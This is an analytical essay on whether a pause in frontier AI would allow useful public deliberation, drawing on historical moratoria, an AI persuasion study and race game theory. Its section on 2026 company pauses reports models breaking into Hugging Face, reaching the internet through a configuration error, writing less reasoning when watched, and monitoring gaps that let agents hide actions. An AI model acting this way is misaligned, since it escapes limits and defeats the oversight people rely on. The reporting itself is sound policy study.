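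An independent committee of nine people with mixed views on nuclear power ran the debate. It spent the first year gathering information. It received 3,952 contributions, which its staff reduced to about 400, and then offered the public four scenarios for the country's energy and economy. Two of the scenarios predated the committee's work, and the committee never explained how it chose the four.

The discussions took place between January and July 1983. There were 1,811 local meetings, most with fewer than 20 people. Unions, churches and other groups held another 1,120, which drew about 19,000 people. The committee sent newsletters to 9,000 schools, and 25 of them reported back.

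Activists had demanded a broad debate about the whole economy, not just reactors, and the committee gave them one. Many of them then found the scenarios too restrictive and the process too slow. The largest anti-nuclear group in the debate refused to discuss the scenarios, and the trade unions ignored the committee's format. The public also had other concerns. In October 1983, 550,000 people marched in The Hague against nuclear missiles, and the share of the public who called energy the most urgent problem had fallen from 50% to 29% in a year. By June 1983, 60% strongly doubted that their opinions would have any influence.

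Activists had expected the committee to be biased and side with the government, but in January 1984 it reported that the public did not want more nuclear power stations for the time being, though the two existing ones could stay open. A separate survey of a representative sample gave a similar result, so the committee's conclusion did not depend on who had chosen to take part, whereas the result in Britain might have.

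In May 1984 somebody leaked a ministry paper that proposed 4,000 megawatts of new nuclear capacity. According to Kernenergie in Nederland's *Brede Maatschappelijke Discussie*, the committee's chairman, Maurits de Brauw, called the 27 million guilders spent on the debate "thrown-away money". The following January the government rejected the debate's conclusions and decided in principle to build, although the public opposed it. It dropped the plan only because of the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, and the Netherlands has built no nuclear power station since.

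Levidow (2022), writing about public debates on technology in general, warns against judging them by how closely governments follow their results. Critics who do so assume a simple form of direct democracy, in which a government has no programme of its own and does not answer to a parliament. This is a fair defence of the Dutch cabinet's legal right to decide, but it doesn't justify asking people to give up their evenings for a debate when the cabinet had already decided.

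Other countries settled the same question by referendum. Kirchhof recounts that Austria voted in 1978, after it had finished building a nuclear power station, and that the reactor never supplied any electricity. France kept opening reactors throughout the Dutch debate and later sold nuclear electricity to its neighbours.

### The call to pause heritable genome editing

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. Their children could inherit the changes. Four months later, 18 scientists and ethicists from several countries called for a global moratorium, including Paul Berg, who had led the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA. In *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing*, Lander, Baylis and colleagues proposed that each country promise not to allow pregnancies with edited embryos for a fixed period. They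 wrote that five years "might be appropriate" (quoted in Genetic Literacy Project, *Top CRISPR researchers want global moratorium on heritable gene editing*, 2019). The moratorium would still allow laboratory research and treatments that change a patient's DNA but not their descendants' DNA.

After the fixed period, a country could go ahead if it gave public notice, consulted other countries, showed that the particular use was justified, and determined that it had "broad societal consensus" at home. This comes closer than any other case to a pause in AI that would end with public agreement. It has a similar gap, because the signatories left each country to decide how to recognise a consensus.

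An international summit of scientists had already set the same condition in 2015, but He Jiankui went ahead anyway. A Chinese court later sent him to prison. By 2019 many countries already banned what he had done, so the moratorium's main purpose would have been to organise the discussion.

Supporters saw the difficulty at once. The Hastings Center's *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing* argued that someone would have to create an appropriate forum before society could reach a consensus. The Center for Genetics and Society's *One Week Later* argued for a binding ban, but described a moratorium as the minimum needed to protect "time and space for public discussion". Jennifer Doudna, who helped invent the editing method, did not sign the call for a moratorium. She backed efforts by national science academies to agree on standards, according to Stem Cell Network NRW's *Call for Moratorium on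 Heritable Genome Editing Published* (2019).

The experts' work went much further than the public's. An international commission set up by science academies reported in 2020, and a World Health Organization committee reported in 2021. Social scientists proposed a global citizens' assembly on the subject in 2020, but the public discussion that followed was mostly small and local. In 2022, for example, a British citizens' jury of 21 people with experience of genetic conditions met for four days. At the end, 17 of them wanted the government to consider changing the law to allow embryo editing for serious conditions. The jurors had an unusually strong interest in the matter, so their vote is little evidence of a consensus among the British public.

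The five-year pause suggested in 2019 would have ended in March 2024, but there was still no agreed way to tell whether any country had reached a consensus. In 2025 three gene-therapy organisations called for another ten years, while American start-ups were raising money for research on editing embryos. The 2019 call did not say who should organise the public discussion, and nobody organised it on anything like the scale needed.

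### What went with useful deliberation

The table shows what each body had to work with. "Bound to answer" means a decision-maker had committed in advance to respond, though not necessarily to agree.

| Case | What stopped, and for how long | Who deliberated | Narrow question? | Deadline? | Bound to answer? | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar, 1974–75 | Riskiest DNA experiments, 7 months | About 140 people, nearly all scientists | Yes | Yes | No | Shaped federal guidelines |
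| Cambridge, 1976–77 | P3 and P4 experiments, 7 months | 8 residents | Yes | Yes, extended | In practice | Became law |
| Britain, 1998–2004 | Commercial GM crops, about 5 years | About 20,000 at open meetings, 77 in closed groups | No | Yes | Only a promise to listen | Minor |
| New Zealand, 2000–01 | GM releases and most field tests, about 16 months | 4 commissioners, after 10,000 submissions | No | Yes | Yes, in 3 months | Strategy accepted, details in part |
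| Netherlands, 1981–84 | Plans for three reactors, with no formal pause | Tens of thousands at local and group meetings | No | Yes | No | Rejected |
| Genome editing, from 2019 | Edited pregnancies, 5 years proposed | Expert committees and small juries | No | Proposed | No | None clear |

Longer pauses and larger turnouts did not lead to more influence. Eight people on the Cambridge board spent about 100 hours each, or 800 hours in total. If the 20,000 people who attended meetings in Britain spent only two hours each, they spent 40,000 hours, 50 times as many, and had far less effect. Deadlines do not explain why some cases succeeded and others failed either, since nearly every case had one.

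A narrow question seems to help, because a council can turn the answer into a rule. But New Zealand's commission had a very broad question and still set the direction of policy. The clearest difference between New Zealand and the Netherlands was that New Zealand's government had promised a reply, while the Dutch government had announced that it might ignore the result. This is another reason for anyone designing an AI pause to get the legislature's commitment first.

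However, that commitment may partly reflect how little a government expected to give up, since a government finds it easy to bind itself when it has no strong preference or expects to like the answer. Cambridge's councillors had no money invested in recombinant DNA, and the board told them to allow research the universities already wanted to do. Van Agt's cabinet wanted reactors and was told not to build them. If the Dutch government had promised a reply, it might just have written a longer refusal. None of the bodies in the table forced a determined government or industry to give up something it badly wanted, which is what a public "no" to superintelligence would have to do.

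Six chosen cases cannot establish a rule. These cases are famous because people argued and wrote about them, and pauses that led to no debate have left fewer records. The three yes-or-no conditions can also combine in eight ways, so six cases cannot cover them all. The cases can still refute the claim that time alone produces deliberation that influences decisions, since the British and Dutch governments both had years to spare and made little use of what the public told them.

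### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Stopping caused little disruption in most of these cases. In Cambridge, a few laboratories at one university stood idle for some months. New Zealand had no GM crop industry to shut down. The AI companies have spent enormous sums on chips and data centres expecting to train stronger models, so they would have much more reason than MIT to fight a pause or work around it.

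Only a handful of companies can train a frontier model, while many universities could splice DNA, so inspectors would have fewer places to visit under an AI pause. But the biologists largely depended on the NIH, which could withdraw a grant from anyone who broke the rules. No single funder has that power over AI companies, and the leading ones are in countries that compete with each other.

AI also develops faster. A nuclear power station takes years to build, so a government that debates for two years can still decide before the first one opens. At the recent pace, the length of tasks that AI can complete would grow about 11-fold in the 14 months that New Zealand's commission took. A pause of that length would hold back far more progress than New Zealand's scientists gave up, and the pressure to end it early would be greater.

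Finally, the Cambridge board based its safeguards on existing work. It started from the NIH guidelines and took its extra rule about weakened bacteria from a study at the University of Michigan. The board could give conditional approval because researchers already knew how to meet the conditions. An assembly on superintelligence might also want to give conditional approval but find that nobody could tell it which precautions would work.

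## Whether a pause in AI would produce useful deliberation

The British and Dutch debates make it easy to imagine a pause in AI being wasted. Critics expect this because they think public attention would drift, lobbying and party politics would take over, and people have little to say about systems nobody has used. They can also point out that AI now argues better than most of the people who would take part.

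### Attention once the pressure is off

The careers charity 80,000 Hours points out in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that politicians fear being blamed for a disaster they were warned about. That fear is strongest while something is going wrong. A legislature that has just passed a pause can say it has acted, and its members can return to subjects that voters rank higher. The pause would also hold back the stronger models whose misbehaviour has been making news. 80,000 Hours expects concern to jump suddenly after future incidents, and by the same reasoning a quiet year would let it fall. People also get used to new technology quickly. The AI safety writer Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse told the podcaster Shapira that it ought to seem very strange that a phone can answer in fluent English, yet people had "gotten over this extremely quickly".

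Advocates can reply that people would keep using finished models, so AI would still affect jobs, and that a pause with an end date would bring the subject back up as the date approached. Interest in 2026 also outlasted any single event. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. In September, the economist Tyler Cowen responded within two days to Klein's call to ban recursive self-improvement, and in November, according to Shapira, PauseAI UK called a march in London. That month, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona was still asking Congress to pause advanced AI "with urgency", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. But she was responding to a new warning from Meta's chief AI officer that superintelligence was arriving. Frightening news kept coming throughout these months, so they are poor evidence of what people would do once it stopped.

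A citizens' assembly can continue for a while after the public loses interest, because its members have already agreed to turn up. The legislature is more likely to lose interest, so an organiser should get its commitment while the subject is still in the news.

### Lobbying and campaigning

AI companies would lose money every month of a pause, giving them more and more reason to spend on ending it. Technology leaders are already putting tens of millions of dollars into super PACs, which can spend without limit on election campaigns, while employee-led groups that want stronger oversight have far smaller budgets, according to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026). The industry can also become more opposed to regulation over time. In May 2023, Sam Altman suggested to a Senate committee that the government license powerful models. Two years later, when Senator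 Ted Cruz asked him about a system of prior government approval, he said it "would be disastrous", according to Undark's *Should Companies Decide Our Tech Future?* (2025).

However, the companies lobby whether or not there is a pause, and a pause could change who gains from a stalemate. Congress blocks bills much more easily than it passes them. Training now continues if Congress does nothing, so the companies only have to block legislation. If a pause lasted until Congress voted to end it, they would have to get a bill passed. A pause with a fixed end date would return the advantage to them, since they could wait for it to expire. Having more money also doesn't guarantee that the companies get what they want. Brookings reports that local opposition has blocked or delayed dozens of AI projects worth billions of dollars.

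Supporters of a pause would also use the time to campaign. In July 2026 nearly 60 content creators moved into a converted hotel in Berkeley for a boot camp on AI safety, partly paid for by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations concerned with AI and human extinction. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* reports that each had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day or leave the house. The video could be about anything that wasn't needlessly cruel or "neglectfully misinformed". This is a reasonable way to reach people who will never read a policy paper, but if both sides spent a pause campaigning this way, the public would hear a great deal about AI without deliberating about it. An assembly can shield its members from the campaigning by giving them time with both sides, but it can't do the same for the millions who might later vote on its proposals.

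### Party lines

Climate change is the usual example of a public debate that failed. A forum post, *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, attributes that failure to motivated reasoning and social rewards. People benefit from sharing the important beliefs of those around them, and they more easily think of arguments that support those beliefs. If a view on AI came to mark someone as a Democrat or a Republican, more information might only give each side better arguments. A legal pause makes this partisan split more likely, because Congress has to vote on it, and the vote pushes each party to take a side before deliberation begins.

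So far the parties have not divided neatly. Democrats are more likely to view data centres negatively, but Republicans including Thomas Massie, Josh Hawley and Marjorie Taylor Greene were questioning the construction boom before Sanders opposed it, according to Mother Jones (2026). Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) finds opposition across party lines and notes that Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, supports a moratorium in her state. Members of Congress from both parties have resisted the national moratorium because they fear falling behind China. Trump's refusal to slow AI, and Sanders's prominence on the other side, could still lead people to take sides on a pause out of party loyalty.

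Deliberation can work on subjects that are already partisan. At Fishkin's weekend near Dallas, many Republicans changed their views on immigration, which divides Americans far more than AI does. But the event changed the views only of those who attended. An organiser who wants the wider public to listen would do better to hold the assembly before most voters know which answer their party prefers.

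### Learning from systems that people can use

Greg Beato told Undark that companies "absolutely should" decide the future of AI. *Superagency*, his book with the investor Reid Hoffman, defends iterative deployment, in which companies release AI in steps and the experience of millions of users shows what needs fixing or regulating. On this view, people learn very little by waiting. An assembly in 2021 could have spent months on chatbots without foreseeing what students would do with ChatGPT, and one that met now to discuss superintelligence would know even less about its subject.

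This objection is strong where mistakes do little harm and people can undo them, as Collingridge also thought. But that kind of learning would continue during a pause, because the existing models would stay in use. A pause might even let people catch up. Suppose a hospital needs 18 months to find out how a model affects its patients, and a better model comes out every six months. By the time it has an answer, the model it studied is three generations old. Schools have had a similar problem, because the release of AI gave them plenty of experience with it but not enough time to act on that experience. *Conflicted on AI Politics* says that pupils compete for grades with classmates who use AI, that most teachers have not adapted, and that learning suffers badly.

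Customers also learn only about the products they use. Experience with ChatGPT would not have prepared them for the break-in at Hugging Face, which involved an unreleased model.

### AI as a participant in the debate

AI could persuade even an attentive and open-minded public to change its mind. The best evidence is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by the University of Oxford and the British government's AI Security Institute that first appeared in June. It included four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

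In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then paired them at random with an AI model or a human persuader for a text conversation. The median conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. Participants then rated the proposal again, and the researchers compared these final ratings with those of a control group who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

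The human persuaders were the most persuasive of 1,154 ordinary people, selected through a tournament, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation on average, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Even so, neither group was more persuasive than the AI.

| Human persuaders | Rise in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
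|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity.

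The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When restricted to human speed and length, the AI did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted one. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

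Most of the effect then wore off. The researchers contacted the participants again in September, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments gave new ratings. The AI's effect on these people had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

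These findings are worrying for anyone planning a public decision on AI, because a pause would leave persuasive models available to everyone. Hackenburg and colleagues note that developers could decide which positions their models will argue for, and developers have billions of dollars at stake in a decision about a pause. A burst of AI messages in the last two weeks before a referendum could have something like the 12.9-point effect, while the same messages a year earlier might have almost none. The effect on votes would probably be smaller in practice, since few people outside a paid study would argue about policy with a stranger for 14 minutes. But people may talk to chatbots every day, and the study did not test repeated persuasion.

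The experiment with the slowed-down AI also suggests a defence. Assembly members who talk face to face hear claims at human speed, so they have time to check one before the next arrives. If organisers use AI to answer members' questions, they can limit the length of its replies and have someone check them. Such rules work well for protecting a hundred people, but protecting an electorate would require rules for the companies' own products.

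### The quarrel over data-centre moratoria

In April 2026 the socialist magazine Jacobin published two opposing articles on data-centre moratoria, and much of their disagreement also applies to a pause in frontier AI. *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* accepts that AI could do serious harm and requires deliberation and democratic control, but argues that stopping construction will produce neither. Moratoria use the familiar tools of "not in my backyard" politics, such as local opposition and red tape, against job losses, carbon emissions and rising energy demand. They work by depriving AI of electricity. Refusing a building permit doesn't give anyone a say in how a company trains its models or who benefits from them.

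The article also argues that moratoria, which people support to stop wealth from piling up in a few hands, would probably concentrate it further and have unfair effects in other parts of the world too. It calls the policy a "massive strategic blunder for the Left". One way this could happen is through scarcity. The biggest companies already own data centres, so if nobody could build more, computing time would become more expensive and the universities and small companies that rent it would fall further behind. Local bans can also push the harm elsewhere. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* reports that developers are moving to nearby districts with weaker protections, and that one project facing opposition in Memphis moved across the state line. The institute, which studies the social effects of AI, takes this as a reason to make the moratorium national.

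The other article, *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026), agrees that a moratorium is not the final goal but calls it the only leverage people have for forcing democratic control. Companies need land, power and permits, so a community that can refuse them has bargaining power. The Guardian's *The fight against AI datacenters isn’t just about tech* (2026) likewise presents the local campaigns as a fight over whether ordinary people have a say in fundamental decisions. This reply is stronger because new institutions take years to set up. If building and training continue in the meantime, companies will have made the most important decisions before any institution exists to review them. Sanders raised a similar concern when he announced his moratorium bill, fearing that Congress was "totally unprepared" for changes already taking place (quoted in Noor, *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce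 bill to pause building of new datacenters*).

Leverage can only win concessions the other side is willing to make. A town can trade a permit for lower electricity bills or cleaner generators, but it cannot make OpenAI submit its training plans to a vote, because OpenAI can build somewhere else. A national halt in training would be much stronger leverage, but the critics are right that it would not by itself create an institution for public deliberation.

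New York's moratorium pauses state environmental permits for the largest data centres for up to a year, and the governor's order directs the environmental department to identify possible rules for them in that time, according to Brookings. Maine's legislature voted to block permits until November 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill because it did not exempt one project that had strong local support. Brookings concludes that a moratorium works only if people use it to collect data, make the industry more open, and get legislators, companies and residents working together. That conclusion is compatible with both Jacobin articles, which differ over whether the halt or the institution should come first. A single law could provide both by stopping the training and creating a citizens' assembly.

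### Deliberating while development continues

A citizens' assembly does not require a pause in AI training. Taiwan's online assembly on fraudulent adverts led to a law within the year, while AI companies continued to improve their models. The UnPopulist's *Can AI Heal the Divides That Social Media Created?* describes AI as a promising aid to consensus on polarising issues, partly because of Taiwan's record with such methods. An assembly does not delay medical treatments or give rivals a head start, so by the illustrative sum it is worth holding even if it has only a small chance of changing anything. Its members can also try the newest models.

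It suits questions that can wait for an answer, such as how chatbots should treat children or whether to tax AI companies. Some questions about the economy can't wait as easily. Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, has argued for what she calls pre-distribution, as her fellow panellists discuss in The UnPopulist. Society would arrange for people to share in the gains from AI before it takes their jobs, instead of compensating them afterwards. That gets harder each year as the present owners build up their position.

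The main weakness of deliberating without a pause is that companies may take the decisive step before the public has decided. Paul Christiano's one-in-three chance of a dangerous superintelligence within a year, at a constant monthly rate, comes to about 40% over the 15 months that a fairly fast assembly and law would take. Ege Erdil's 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 comes to about 12% over the same period. Someone who agrees with Erdil might reasonably start an assembly without pausing training, but on Christiano's estimate this would carry a large risk that the assembly reports too late.

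A company that expected an unfavourable decision would also have a reason to hurry, for example by releasing a model for anyone to download while that was still legal. A legislature could reduce this danger by letting a regulator halt training if a company came close to the step under discussion. The regulator would have to recognise when a company was that close, possibly with only the company's own evidence.

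### What happened after the 2023 letter

The 2023 letter is a rough test of deliberation without a pause. The six-month pause it called for would have ended on 22 September 2023 if the laboratories had stopped when the letter appeared. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI grew from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, while the share who had heard a lot about AI grew only from 26% to 33%. ChatGPT had come out just before the first survey, so the letter can't account for all of the increase.

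Officials, executives and experts did most of the talking. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer opened a series of forums on AI on 13 September, nine days before the pause would have ended. The first was closed to the public, and its guests included Altman, Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. President Biden signed an executive order on AI at the end of October, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Britain held its AI Safety Summit in November, and the People's Panel followed it from outside.

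Critics can take this as evidence that halting training for six months would have produced a few more meetings among important people. Advocates can answer that the meetings lacked urgency because nothing had stopped. The record fits both accounts, but it does show that a call for a pause can attract a lot of attention without delaying AI, and that this attention did not lead to public deliberation by itself, since nobody had organised any.

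### The companies' pauses of 2026

Rodriguez recounts that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks because of Astra's skill at hacking, so that it could tighten security and do more safety tests. It restarted the run on 28 August. The extra tests had not settled whether Astra was safe, partly because the model wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it.

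The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents look for ways out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, OpenAI fixed them, and training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause therefore lasted 11 days at most.

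| Pause | Length | Purpose | What ended it | The public's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | A few weeks | Security and safety tests | OpenAI's decision | None |
| OpenAI, September | 11 days at most | Security after a model got online | OpenAI's decision, after its own tests | None |
| Anthropic, announced in November | At least 6 weeks | Slower progress, as part of Amodei's plan for pacing | Anthropic will decide | None |

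OpenAI gave its account of the September restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. Outsiders had only a limited role. The safety groups METR and Redwood Research had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

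These pauses are weak evidence about how the public would use a pause, because nobody asked the public to do anything and a few weeks is too short to convene an assembly. They are better evidence about pauses that companies control. OpenAI could set a clear goal and meet it in days because it chose both the problem and the test for whether it was solved. Deliberation needs a longer pause, and Rodriguez explains that a company is unlikely to provide one on its own because every week of waiting gives competitors a chance to win over its customers, investors and best researchers.

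### Whether to involve the public at all

Some people who fear advanced AI would rather not involve the public, because they worry about a reaction that nobody can predict or control. The 2026 debate gave them some support. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, thought anxiety about AI was rational but called ten days of public conversation in September "absurd and irresponsible". *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a sceptical essay in Breakthrough Journal about predictions of catastrophe, concludes that the debate "does not appear to be making us any smarter". It describes a cycle in which breathless reports of frightening AI behaviour are followed by debunkings that blame bad programming or poor security.

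Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, wrote in November in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that some of her colleagues treat the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god" that one could awaken, with wildly varying results. She disagrees, and thinks that involving the public is not very dangerous. She also considers the harm from too much regulation tiny compared with the harm from too little, and sees little risk that a halt in AI would last for an extremely long time. She compares people who worry about such a long halt to someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case he can never get warm again. If she is right about both regulation and the length of a halt, a public that overreacts would do little damage, because its mistakes would mostly slow AI down.

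The weak point in that reasoning is that a frightened public's mistakes might not favour a halt. In the CBS News poll, most Americans thought their country must develop AI faster than China, and a scare about Chinese AI could turn that view into support for a race. People might also stop new data centres and feel that they had dealt with the problem, while training continued on the chips already installed. Still, leaving the public out would leave the decision with the companies, not with calm and well-informed people.

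*Conflicted on AI Politics* describes a more everyday version of the problem. Its author wants people to take AI's risks seriously and often agrees with the conclusions of AI's opponents, but not with their reasons. He or she has decided to keep objecting to bad arguments while trying to emphasize points of agreement more. This loses the movement some allies in the short run. But support based on a false claim about AI may vanish when someone disproves the claim, and a pause meant to last more than a year would give the companies plenty of time to do that.

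## Whether a pause would hand the lead to others

A pause of more than a year would give anyone who had not joined it plenty of time to keep developing AI. The strong form of the rivalry objection applies even if frontier AI is dangerous, the choice belongs to the public, and Americans would spend 15 months deliberating well. If Chinese companies trained stronger models throughout those months, someone else would control the technology by the time Americans reached a careful judgement about it, and would still build superintelligence without consulting anyone.

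The Trump administration holds this view most openly. On 19 November 2026, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The next day his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

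OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that America's lead over China was narrow and shrinking, and Amodei's case against a pause starts from the danger that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, opposed the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025, warning that a ban by one country alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). As evidence, he cited a plan announced by Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

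Landemore and Tang call the race between countries the best excuse for the race between companies, because American laboratories and officials cite China whenever anyone proposes binding rules. They may be right about the motive, but a pause could still give China the lead.

### Who might take the lead

Critics usually name China as the rival that would gain from a pause. A pause could also favour less careful companies, developers who release their models openly, and military programmes that the law exempts.

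A company that pauses alone first falls behind its domestic competitors. Rodriguez expects that if OpenAI halted for a month today, its competitors would gain about a month. If a competitor's AI could do all the work of AI research, the competitor might make several months of progress in that time, so a company that pauses alone would fall further behind as AI improves. A moratorium avoids this problem among American companies by stopping them all at once. A company could still try to train abroad. Trump said on 20 November that he would not let American companies build data centres overseas, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). He wants to keep the investment at home, but such a rule would also block the easiest way to get around a pause.

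Openly released models are harder to contain. Chinese president Xi Jinping has urged countries to adopt open-source AI and proposed a shared community for it among the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, Russia and India. If Chinese developers kept releasing stronger models during an American pause, American hospitals and start-ups could download them too, so the United States would lose less than if China kept the models secret. But criminals could also download them, and nobody could take them back. Whoever drafts the pause would have to decide whether to let Americans run foreign models of a kind that American companies were barred from building.

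A pause that exempted military work could hand the lead to a country's own armed forces. A developer could train its next model under a defence contract while citizens spent the pause discussing a system that already existed in secret. Foreign governments could not tell how much work the exemption covered, and would probably assume it covered a lot. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its opponents. Commanders with that aim have little reason to respect a civilian pause. A law could apply the training limit to armed forces while still letting them use existing models.

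### How long the lead would last

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, estimated at the start of 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap had ranged from four to 14 months, and no Chinese model had taken the lead.

That estimate is almost a year old. It also compares only released models, so it misses any that companies use only internally. A developer that tunes its models to do well on benchmarks can also look closer to the frontier than it is. Bessent's remark in November that the Chinese were "probably many years behind" was about their efforts to make their own chips, not their models.

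If the leader stops for *P* months and starts with a lead of *g* months, a rival working at *r* times the leader's normal pace finishes

*r* × *P* − *g*

months ahead. For example, a rival that starts four months behind and keeps up the leader's pace ends a 15-month pause 11 months ahead. If it moves at half that pace, because it no longer has a leader to copy, it ends 3.5 months ahead. The table adds the average and the largest of Epoch AI's gaps.

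| Gap at the start | Rival at the leader's pace | Rival at half pace |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 11 months ahead | 3.5 months ahead |
| 7 months | 8 months ahead | Half a month ahead |
| 14 months | 1 month ahead | 6.5 months behind |

A shorter pause changes the result a great deal. If an assembly met first and training stopped only for the last six months, a rival that started four months behind would end two months ahead if it worked at full pace, or one month behind at half pace. The leader would also recover some of its loss through catch-up growth after the pause.

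The half-pace case assumes that Chinese developers depend on American ones. Chinese developers can learn from American ones by reading their papers, studying their products and training new models on the answers of American models. But American models would stay in use during a pause, so Chinese developers could keep copying them until they caught up. A rival might therefore catch up at full pace in four months, then slow to half pace for the remaining 11 months of the pause, which would put it 5.5 months ahead.

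The best reason to expect China to move more slowly is its limited access to advanced chips. AsiaOne reports that the most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy under licence is the H200, which is in Nvidia's second tier. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its limits again to include foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent noted that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s while they tried to build their own supply. Beijing may be willing to accept a difficult year or two to stop depending on American suppliers. Trump acknowledged that China would make its own chips if the United States refused to sell them.

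Other evidence points to a faster rival. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones, reportedly after training it with a fraction of the computing power. Its researchers had found better methods of their own rather than only copying. A steady gap of some months doesn't show whether a company depends on copying, because a good copier with plenty of chips and an original laboratory with too few could both stay seven months behind. No Chinese company has yet led, so how fast one would advance with nobody ahead of it is a guess. But even if Chinese companies slowed to half their current pace, the United States would probably lose most or all of its lead by pausing alone for 15 months.

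### When only one side consults its public

The objection is especially difficult for people who want a pause on democratic grounds. A government that pauses to consult its citizens may lose the lead to one that doesn't, and the new leader's values could then spread along with its technology. On this view, a democracy protects self-government by staying ahead, even if that means skipping a public consultation.

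One reply is that the fear of losing the lead would excuse almost any decision made without the public. Patel and Wilson argue that competition between states has already marginalised public voices on AI. If the race justifies not consulting people now, it will justify it even more next year, when the stakes are higher. The leading country could build superintelligence without its citizens ever having a say, which is the result the race was supposed to prevent.

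Another reply is that much of the consultation can happen while training continues, so the halt need not last longer than the lead. An authoritarian government can also stop its companies faster than a democracy can, because it has no legislature to persuade. But it can restart them just as fast, and its citizens could not easily expose a secret laboratory. A democracy that has paused by statute is easier to trust because its journalists, courts and opposition parties would be watching, but this scrutiny gives its rival an advantage.

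Americans could also hear the whole objection and still choose to pause. Polls suggest that many would put safety ahead of keeping a lead over China, although few pollsters have asked about a complete halt. For someone who thinks AI development needs public consent, the decision to pause would be legitimate even if it turned out badly. But Americans cannot consent on behalf of people in Taiwan or Japan, who would be more directly affected if China took the lead.

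### The race as a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt

Whether one side's pause leads the other to pause depends partly on what each side wants. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two simple models. In both, each of two governments chooses to pause or race without knowing what the other will do. The invented numbers below show how much a government values each outcome.

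| The government's choice | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 4 | 0 |
| Race, in a stag hunt | 3 | 2 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each government does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing gives it a payoff of 5 instead of 4 if the rival pauses, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both governments therefore race and get 2 each, although each would have got 4 if both had paused. Promising to pause doesn't help, because each would do better by breaking its promise.

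In the stag hunt, a government prefers to pause if it expects its rival to pause. If *p* is the probability that the rival pauses, pausing is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so pausing is better when *p* is more than two thirds. A government that thinks its rival has a 60% chance of pausing will therefore race. If the rival reasons in the same way, both will race, even though each would prefer that both pause.

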